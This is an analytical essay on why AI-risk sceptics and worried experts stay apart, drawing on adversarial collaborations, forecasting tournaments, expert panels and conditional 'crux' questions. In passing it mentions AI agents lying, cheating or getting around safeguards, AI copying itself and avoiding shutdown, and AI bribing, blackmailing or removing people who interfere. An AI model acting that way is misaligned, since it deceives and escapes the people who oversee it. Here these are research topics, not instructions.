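Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, but much of this time went on reading, forecasting and writing. The moderators ran about 35 one-hour calls between opponents, or around three hours for each participant. Few people would expect that to be enough to change a colleague's mind about their life's work. The institute wonders whether participants would have changed their views more if they had met in person and continued for longer.

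The sceptics also spent more time on the project, a median of 80 hours compared with 31 for the worried group, although the researchers had asked everyone for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. Some of the difference comes from the sceptics' extra reading and question sessions, which mostly presented the other side's case. The worried group had no comparable sessions on the sceptics' case. The project is therefore a fairly good test of whether the case for AI risk persuades sceptical forecasters, but a weaker test of whether the sceptics' case persuades people who work on AI safety.

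The selection of participants matters at least as much. In the tournament, the experts' median risk estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. At the start of the follow-up, the worried group's median was 250 times the sceptics'. The questions differed slightly, since the follow-up counted an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, but most of the increase in the gap surely comes from choosing people at the extremes. Anyone who put the risk at 5% was unlikely to be invited, though such people may be the easiest to persuade.

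The sceptics had also already been through a tournament that encouraged others to persuade them. People who found the usual arguments convincing would have been less likely to end up below 1% and qualify as sceptics. The sceptics' failure to change their minds is therefore weak evidence of how a typical scientist or official would respond to the same arguments.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

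To check whether participants had talked past each other, Rosenberg and colleagues asked them at the end for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared the arguments each group gave for its own side with those its opponents gave for that side.

The lists matched well. The worried group correctly reported that the sceptics doubted theoretical arguments, doubted that anything could easily kill everyone, and argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. The sceptics correctly reported that the worried group saw alignment as a hard technical problem, expected competition to make developers careless, and thought past trends were a poor guide to something unprecedented.

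A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics left out the worried group's opening argument, that many things must go *right* for humanity to survive. A person can reproduce most of an opponent's arguments without understanding why the opponent expects catastrophe by default.

Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the worried group and one was dissatisfied. In the worried group, six were satisfied with the sceptics and three were not. Some on both sides complained that the others had misunderstood them or got facts wrong. But ignorance of the other side's case can't explain much of a 250-fold difference between people who could summarise it this well.

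### Different forecasts of the near and distant future

The two sides' estimates mostly stayed apart even when they assumed the same near-term events. The strongest convergent crux would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair. This suggests that they disagree about what would make AI dangerous, not just about whether it will happen soon. The tournament supports this interpretation, since its experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate on the near-term questions that had resolved.

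The two groups' long-term expectations differ far more. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, with a median of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the sceptics answered "never".

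The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might take much longer to automate than the rest, as happened with self-driving cars. Physical skills, which an AI would need to control resources in the real world, could lag behind mental ones. People might also build powerful AI but choose not to use it widely, or find it too expensive. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance by 2100, while the worried group gave it 4%. Worried participants replied that AI with human-level abilities would speed up AI research, and that it could act without robots, through computer systems or by bribing and blackmailing people.

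At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked when a very bad outcome might occur, such as extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or very low human well-being.

| When the first bad outcome happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. This is true, but the two groups seem to have different disasters in mind. For the years before 2100, the sceptics' medians for the separate outcomes come to about 6.5 percentage points for very low well-being and only 0.06 for extinction. The worried group's come to 3 points for very low well-being and 15.5 for extinction. Medians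 don't add up exactly, but the contrast is too large for that to matter. Some of the apparent agreement over 1,000 years comes from adding together outcomes to which the two sides assign very different probabilities.

In the same survey, the groups were furthest apart on whether a powerful AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100. The worried group put the probability at 12% and the sceptics at 0.02%. They were much closer on whether people would use AI to cause extinction, at 0.5% and 0.03%. The sceptics thought that an AI could have many different goals and that few of them would require wiping out humanity. The worried participants thought that almost any ambitious goal would give an AI a reason to take resources that people need, or to remove people who might interfere.

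The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains less of the disagreement than the sceptics' arguments might suggest. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1% and the other group's was 32%. This gap is smaller than the one for existential catastrophe, but still very large.

### Different starting points

The last explanation is that the two sides disagree mainly about things other than AI. They differed in how far they trusted long theoretical arguments and in what they thought normally happens. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents.

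Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI will kill everyone after humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while worried participants thought it was the claim that humanity will go on living safely alongside something more intelligent than itself. One worried participant, under the alias Teshi, called these two styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure".

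This fits what three sceptics said at the end, when they named the long chain of steps needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the other side. But it doesn't explain why someone adopts one default and not the other. A useful test, suggested by a reader of the institute's summary, is whether the worried group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. If its members trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

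Another reader argued that if a complicated argument doesn't persuade intelligent people with a good record of prediction, that is strong evidence that the argument isn't good enough. The reader also thought the incentives were lopsided, because the worried side's members are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising their estimate from 0.1% to 2%. The first point is reasonable, but it would be stronger if the sceptics had been a random sample of good forecasters. The second could explain why worried people don't give up their view, but it makes the sceptics' failure to change their minds harder to explain, since they had so little to lose.

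Personality may also play a part. The sceptics spent more time on each question, met deadlines more often and answered emails more readily, so the institute suspects they may be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the worried group might be more open to new experiences. Both ideas are little more than speculation, because each group had only 11 people and the researchers recruited the two groups in different ways.

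### What Aumann's agreement theorem implies

Robert Aumann, a mathematician, proved a theorem that makes such a stalemate look strange. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, summarise it. Two people must give an event the same probability if they meet these conditions:

1. They are rational and update their beliefs by the rules of probability.
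2. They have identical *priors*, the probabilities they held before getting any evidence.
3. Their current estimates, and their rationality, are *common knowledge*, so that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

Two people can reach the same estimate without having seen the same evidence. Suppose Ann and Bob both start with a 10% estimate of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. Ann then learns something that triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. Bob separately learns something that divides the original odds by 111, giving 1 to 999, or 0.1%. If their evidence is independent, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is from the other's new estimate alone. Both should then combine the two pieces of evidence and arrive at odds of 3 to 999, or about 0.3%.

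If Ann keeps her estimate at 25% after hearing Bob's, she is ignoring evidence that she knows he has. So if two people keep disagreeing, at least one of the conditions must be false.

In the 2023 project, the two sides knew each other's estimates reasonably well because they discussed their forecasts on a shared platform. It is less clear whether participants in the tournament did, since the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated what others would forecast.

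Participants clearly lacked confidence in each other's rationality. One sceptic complained that the worried group spent too much time "in silos that lack ideological diversity". Someone who believes this will treat a 25% estimate as a product of the silo and learn little about AI from it. Karger and colleagues go further and suggest that participants were in fact biased in their reasoning, in which case the first condition fails too.

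Bostrom and colleagues single out identical priors as a doubtful assumption in practice. Rosenberg and colleagues likewise write that the two groups started with different priors and got little new evidence from discussion. By the end, the median worried participant's odds of catastrophe were about 200 times the median sceptic's. If two such people had shared all their evidence and agreed on how strong it was, their prior odds would have to differ by the same factor.

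That is a lot to attribute to beliefs that come before any evidence. The starting points that participants described also aren't priors in this strict sense. People learn from history that the world usually changes slowly, and from biology that humans have wiped out other species. They could in principle argue about which of these facts is the better guide to AI. Given the theorem, the two sides therefore have less excuse for disagreeing than "different priors" suggests, but we can't tell from it which side is mistaken.

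### Adversarial collaboration in other fields

AI risk may be an unusually difficult subject, so it helps to know what happens when scientists in other fields try to work through their disagreements together. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects replied.

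About 34% (roughly ten people) reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% (roughly seven) reported no change, and 41% (roughly twelve) said it was complicated. Many in the last group described partial movement, such as learning when one side's theory holds and when the other's does.

None of the scholars who replied said the results had favoured the other side more than their own. Five thought their opponents had changed their minds too little, given the evidence. Two opposing sides can't both have done better than each other, so at least some of these scholars probably overestimated how well the results supported their side, unless those who did badly chose not to reply.

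Even these modest figures are probably too high. Everyone who replied came from a project that had reached publication or was close to it, and the survey relied on their memories instead of comparing their beliefs before and after the project. Philip Tetlock, one of the three researchers, has long promoted adversarial collaboration and also worked on both AI projects.

The scientists in these collaborations ran experiments together, so they had new data to respond to. The participants in the AI risk collaborations mainly had one another's arguments, many of which they had heard before.

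*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute between two camps of researchers. People overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and the camps disagreed about whether they do so even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in their own community. Language models extracted the competing claims and proposed initial designs, which the researchers refined into two experiments. The data showed the extra overestimation, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses then converged. The opponents here had a question that an experiment could answer during the project. This is only one case, and Mellers and colleagues didn't test whether the language models made any difference.

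Joint experiments can end up testing only peripheral predictions. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports a test from an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, explains that researchers need experiments for which every theory makes a prediction, and that this can push them towards predictions that no theory depends on heavily. A theory can then lose without its supporters having much reason to give it up. People looking for a shared crux about AI face the same risk, because the questions that both sides will accept may be ones that neither cares about much.

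### Newcomers and experts at a public event

Arguments about AI risk do shift some people's views. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing will better understand human values. The audience then asked questions.

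About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. They chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed where they were. The change depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

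| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, so the experts' estimates didn't stay the same merely because they were already near the top of the scale. The simplest explanation is that an argument persuades people most the first time they hear it. This would also explain much of the stalemate in the institute's projects, whose participants had already heard most of the arguments.

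The evidence has several weaknesses. It comes from a before-and-after survey with no comparison group. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. Some people may have felt they were supposed to sound more worried afterwards. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior familiarity only at the end. People impressed by the talk might look back and decide they had known only a little, which would produce some of the pattern by itself.

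The experts' result is especially fragile because it depends on two people who lowered their estimates. Even if experts were as likely to raise their estimates as people who knew "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten experts would raise theirs.

A large shift also doesn't show that newcomers ended up closer to the truth. They heard mainly one side, from a skilled advocate, and became more confident in their answers. A persuasive sceptic might have moved them just as far in the other direction. If first exposure matters this much, some of the disagreement among experts could depend on which side each of them heard first.

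### What a project gains when nobody moves

A debate that changes nobody's mind can still show what to try next. After 80 hours of work, reading lists and sessions with experts, it looks much less likely that sceptical forecasters would become worried if someone explained the arguments to them properly, though that was a reasonable expectation before 2023. Repeating the same arguments with similar people would probably achieve little. Funders might do more good by paying for tests, with both sides agreeing in advance how to interpret the results.

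The participants also found common ground that isn't obvious from their headline estimates of 20% for one group and 0.12% for the other. Both sides expect very capable AI this century, and several sceptics objected to the idea that they weren't concerned. One of them regarded even a 1% risk as high.

Scholars in other fields report similar benefits. Isch and colleagues surveyed 29 who had tried adversarial collaboration. Most found it harder than their usual work, but most also thought it produced better research, and none thought it produced worse. Having to justify each choice to an opponent made some of them notice choices they had been making arbitrarily. Twenty-seven would do it again, although nine of these would want the right opponent or question.

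Isch and colleagues also recommend that opponents write down their beliefs, and what each possible result would imply, before the results arrive. This makes it harder for anyone to claim afterwards that they had expected the outcome. The 22 participants in the AI project did this for more than 30 questions, most of which are due to resolve by 2030, so there is a record of what each participant said would change their mind.

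## Do beliefs change when the questions are answered?

When one of the 2030 questions resolves, researchers can ask participants for a new estimate of the risk and compare it with the one they said they would hold. If a sceptic predicted that a "yes" would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but reports 0.2% after a "yes", their estimate has risen much less than they expected.

Nobody seems to have tested whether beliefs about existential risk from AI change when the questions are answered, partly because most of the questions from the 2023 project won't be answered for another four years. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a similar test on political experts, and one AI researcher published in advance how he would change his mind if AI won a gold medal in a mathematics contest.

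### How to measure the change

A conditional forecast is the average of the estimates a person expects to hold across all the futures in which the crux turns out a certain way. A single mismatch between the forecast and the person's later estimate therefore shows little. Someone who expected to be at 40% after a war between major powers might be at 30% because alignment research had gone well in the meantime. If people moved only a quarter as far as they predicted across dozens of questions, other news probably wouldn't explain the gap. Even then, 22 people's reactions to one event wouldn't be 22 independent tests, because they would all have seen the same other news.

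Researchers also need the right starting point for measuring a change in belief. In the 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether two major powers would be officially at war for at least a year by 2030. The worried group's median forecasts were an 11.5% chance of a "yes", a 40% risk of catastrophe if it happened and an 18.9% risk if it didn't. Someone with these views would start with an overall risk estimate of about 21.3%. If such a war has lasted eleven months and this person thinks it 90% likely to last a twelfth, their estimate should already have risen to 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 18.9, or about 37.9%. If the war then lasts the full year, their estimate will rise by only about two more points when the question resolves.

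The war raised this person's estimate by almost 19 points, but a researcher who compared estimates from the week before and the week after would conclude that it had hardly mattered. It is better to ask for new estimates at regular intervals and compare the last one with the estimate from the day of the conditional forecast.

### How political experts explained their failures

Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock was struck by how fundamental the disagreements were among respected analysts about the course of the cold war. Tetlock spent the next two decades collecting experts' predictions and going back to them once the outcomes were known. He describes the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

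For some predictions, Tetlock asked the experts how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. These answers imply how much an expert should change their mind once the outcome is known. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of their own view, and thinks an event has a 90% chance of happening if that view is right and a 40% chance if the rival view is right. If the event doesn't happen, the odds on their own view should fall from 4:1 to 2:3, because they gave the event a 10% chance of not happening under their own view and a 60% chance under the rival view. The expert should now be 40% sure of their own view, so an expert who says 70% has made a quarter of the change their earlier answers imply.

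Tetlock found that experts whose predictions failed changed their minds much less than their own earlier answers required. Experts whose predictions succeeded came closer to the change they had committed to. Those who explained most events through one big idea were the most reluctant to change their minds after a failure.

Some experts whose forecasts had failed said that the predicted event had almost happened. For example, experts who had expected communist hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union could point to the coup of August 1991, which might have succeeded with more competent plotters. Others said that they were wrong only about the timing, that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, or that theirs had been the safer mistake.

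Any of these excuses may be true in a given case. But experts who had been right rarely volunteered that they had almost been wrong, which makes the excuses suspicious as a group. If history is full of near misses, some successful predictions must have been lucky, and the people who made them should have become less confident too.

### The mathematics olympiad

In the 2022 tournament, participants forecast when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert said 2030. An AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, when Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

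The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of its report on the tournament's accuracy, gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened on this and three other measures of AI progress:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
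| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off each time. The experts had thought the olympiad result about 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on the speed of AI progress should therefore have favoured the experts with about 79% confidence after that result alone. The other three results also favour the experts, but multiplying all four ratios together would overstate the evidence, because a general speed-up in AI would have raised every score.

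The experts' advantage disappeared across the full set of 38 resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest, so the short-range questions didn't settle whose long-range forecasts to trust, which the tournament's designers had hoped they would.

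The lack of an observed relationship between accuracy and views on risk is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the questions did not identify skill well. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. The questions also covered topics other than AI, such as hydrogen, so a participant who understood AI unusually well could have lost that advantage by forecasting the other topics poorly.

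The correlations use the risk estimates that participants gave in 2022, so they also can't show whether the olympiad changed anyone's mind. To find out, someone would have to ask the same 169 people for new estimates.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a long-running argument about how suddenly AI would advance. Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, expected sudden leaps. In late 2021 they looked for a question on which their views led to different predictions, and settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

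In February 2022 Christiano posted what he would conclude if he lost. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from about 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, from about 30% to 50%. He would also give Yudkowsky one bit of credit (log₂ 2), because Yudkowsky had thought the outcome twice as likely as Christiano had. Someone who had trusted them equally would then favour Yudkowsky's view at two-to-one odds.

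Christiano had also written that a gold medal without the hardest problem would shift his view in the same direction, but by less. The two men had agreed on a rule for identifying that problem, usually the sixth. Gemini Deep Think solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, so the smaller shift applies.

Neither of them seems to have published a before-and-after estimate that would complete the test. Even so, Christiano's post is a good model for others, because readers can see roughly how much he should have changed his view, and he can't now claim that a gold medal means nothing. The episode also shows how slowly such bets settle an argument. Yudkowsky had only committed to a probability of more than 16%, so a win could strongly support his wider theory only if it came with several more like it.

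### Where the 2030 cruxes stand

The participants in the 2023 project made similar commitments on more than 30 questions. The table gives the median forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues recorded for some of the most informative questions and for several that AI's recent progress has made interesting. It also shows where each question appears to stand in December 2026. Each pair under "chance" lists the worried group's figure first, then the sceptics'. The medians in a row may come from different people, so they don't have to be consistent with each other as one person's forecasts would.

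| Subject of the question | Chance of "yes" | Worried group's risk estimate if yes / no | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes / no | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off | 25%, 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% | Apparently open |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20%, 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% | Apparently open |
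| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% | Open |
| Theoretical solution to alignment | 5%, 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% | Open |
| Median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% | Apparently open |
| Technology able to cause extinction is expected by 2100 | 40%, 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% | Apparently open |
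| Evidence of misalignment | 40%, 1% | 20% / 12% | 0.25% / 0.15% | Open to dispute |
| AI writes and deploys new AI | 10%, 2% | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.10% | Open to dispute |
| Investment in AI falls | 12%, 5% | 10% / 25.8% | 0.05% / 0.11% | Open |
| AI's skill at forecasting | 33%, 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% | Happened, on a plain reading |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10%, 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% | Happened, on a plain reading |

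METR's best-known measurements are of the length of software tasks an AI can complete, so they don't settle the METR question. In May 2026, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert about three hours. An AI could do much better than that without being able to survive on its own. If evaluators do find something alarming, people may well argue over whether it happened "in the wild", as the criteria require.

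The two questions marked as open to dispute depend heavily on their criteria. Ajeya Cotra's thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating or getting around safeguards are evidence of misalignment in the everyday sense, but it is harder to say whether they are what the forecasters had in mind. The most relevant document on AI that writes AI is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. It reports that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. That isn't yet a "yes", but it is far from the 2% chance the sceptics gave.

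Investment in AI has risen, whereas a fall would have cut the worried group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 10%. The Clark Center's *AI Risks* (2026), an article from a body that regularly polls economists, puts this year's spending by the largest cloud-computing companies at around $800 billion. It also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that American investment in AI will rise from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027. The article introduces a poll of economists on whether this boom endangers the economy, not on whether AI endangers humanity, but a crash would bear on the crux because investment would fall.

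### Two surprising answers that were never cruxes

AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

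The participants in the 2023 project had said that an error of 28 years wouldn't change their views about AI risk much. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was slightly lower if AI solved novel mathematics problems than if it didn't, while the sceptics' was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. The sceptics also thought AI was more likely to solve such problems, giving it a 20% chance compared with the worried group's 10%.

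A sceptic who still gives a 0.12% risk today is doing what sceptics said they would do, so it's unfair to accuse them of ignoring a result that was supposed to change their mind. Critics can still argue that the conditional forecast was unreasonable, for instance because a machine that outdoes mathematicians might outwit the people trying to control it.

Forecasting is a similar case. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Neither group had expected to learn much from this result, though the sceptics' median would have doubled to 0.2%. Alexander lists conditional forecasts as a remaining challenge for these systems, so it is too early to rely on them to find cruxes.

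These two questions were among the easiest to settle early because they are about what AI can do. Rapid progress in AI capabilities doesn't settle the questions that mattered most to either group, such as those about alignment, war and lethal technology.

### Asking the same people again

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, provides better evidence of changing minds. In the summer of 2025 its members estimated how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 on this scale, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The panel answered again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two sets of answers:

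| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Turnover among participants can't explain these changes, because the comparison includes only people who took part both times, among them 264 experts and superforecasters. The gap between experts and superforecasters also halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. Views on existential risk didn't move comparably during four months of debate in the 2022 tournament, though a question about AI's importance may be easier to agree on.

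Most people's views on the importance of AI changed little over nine months in which AI beat most expectations. Of those asked, 74% ended within one level of their earlier answer. Another 15% moved more than one level towards thinking AI more important, and nearly as many, 11%, moved more than one level towards thinking it less important.

It is hard to judge whether the panel's beliefs changed too little, because nobody asked its members in 2025 how much they would change their minds if AI progressed quickly. Anyone who already expected rapid progress had no reason to change their mind, but most members' forecasts of specific capabilities were too low for that to be true of them. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel's forecasts were lower. AI scored 40% by the end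 of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The scale also measures how much AI will matter, not how much harm it will do. Agriculture, for example, is at level 9, and few people would call it a catastrophe. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. So a superforecaster could move from 7.5 to 8 without becoming more worried about extinction.

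A later round of the panel could directly test beliefs about risk. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and at 5% and 10% if it is rapid. If progress has been rapid, the institute can ask the same experts again in 2031 and see whether their median estimate for 2100 has moved close to 10%.

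Deciding whether progress was rapid will be difficult. When the panel launched, the institute reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. A reader pointed out that the experts had been asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched reality, not how likely the scenario was. The institute corrected its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The two figures can differ a lot. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the chance that it would win a majority would be zero.

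Letting the panel decide whether progress was rapid would also weaken the later test, because an expert who didn't want to raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe could say that progress had been only moderate. Using separate judges would be safer, as would defining rapid progress by measurements that nobody on the panel controls.

### Asking different people

A lower risk estimate in a later, separate survey doesn't necessarily mean that experts became less worried as AI became more powerful. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The 2026 panel's experts gave 2% to 10% on a similar question, depending on the speed of progress.

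Beliefs may have changed, but the figures don't show that they did. The tournament recruited people to forecast existential risks, while the panel includes economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. If these groups had always disagreed, the median would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind.

The same caution applies to superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, they expected slower AI progress than experts did. In the spring of 2026, the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Some of this apparent reversal is probably real, given how far the superforecasters on the panel moved between its own rounds. But some of it may arise because the tournament and the panel had different members and asked different questions.

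News reports of surveys are even harder to use. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is a view about policy, which a researcher might come to because their estimate of the risk had risen or because a slowdown had started to look achievable. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* come only from employees who chose to sign, so they don't show how many people read the statement and disagreed.

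The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* surveyed economists who were not recruited for their interest in AI, which makes them a useful contrast. Weighted by the respondents' confidence, 46% of the American panel agreed that AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person over the next ten years, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. The European results were almost the same. Participants in the 2023 project expected to learn almost nothing about existential risk from near-term growth, so even a sharp change in these percentages would be weak evidence about that dispute.

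### Why an answer can leave beliefs alone

People sometimes have good reasons not to change their beliefs when a question resolves. They may have seen the answer coming, as with a war that has already lasted eleven months, or the question may not have captured what they cared about.

The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone who had doubted that governments would ever intervene should still have learned a good deal from the order.

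People can also change their beliefs less than they predicted. Rosenberg and colleagues consider a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous will picture a "yes" as a machine defying powerful governments, while someone who doesn't will picture a trivial incident that meets the criteria only on a technicality. If the trivial incident happens, the worried person will rightly shift less than they predicted, since it wasn't the event they had in mind.

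People also learn more about what an answer means. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, which is partly why he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous problem by the end of 2027. Beforehand, a person might reasonably have taken such a proof as a sign that AI could do almost any intellectual work. Now that they have seen how AI does mathematics and where it still struggles, they might infer a narrower ability from it.

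This last reason is the hardest to assess, because it is available to everybody after every surprise. Tetlock's experts could have used it too.

### Telling a reinterpretation from an excuse

The best protection is a written record made before the answer arrives. It should contain the person's estimate under each possible answer, as in the 2023 project, and the reason the answer would matter to them. For example, someone might write that the METR finding would alarm them because it would show that AI can escape human control. If evaluators then report an AI that copied itself but was easy to shut down, the person can point to the note to explain why their estimate changed less than they had predicted. Without the note, nobody can tell whether they thought of this distinction before or after the report.

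When someone's belief doesn't change after a question is answered, it helps to ask how they would have responded to the opposite answer. Yael, the worried participant in the METR example, expected to lower her estimate from 22.9% to 19.4% if METR didn't find the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030. Suppose that in 2031 she stays at 22.9% because she thinks the evaluators hardly looked. This is a fair point if they ran few tests. But if she would have accepted a "yes" from the same tests as proof of danger, a "no" has to lower her estimate at least a little.

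An honest reinterpretation should also change a person's other forecasts. Todd, for example, reviewed his own record and identified two mistakes. He had assumed that AI progress would slow partway back to its pace before 2024, and that a benchmark score would rise by a fixed number of points each period. A score that goes from 2% to 4% in one period is more likely to reach 8% in the next than 6%, because low scores come closer to doubling than to rising by a fixed amount. He reports that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. He chose which forecasts to score, so this isn't an independent audit, but anyone can check the numbers.

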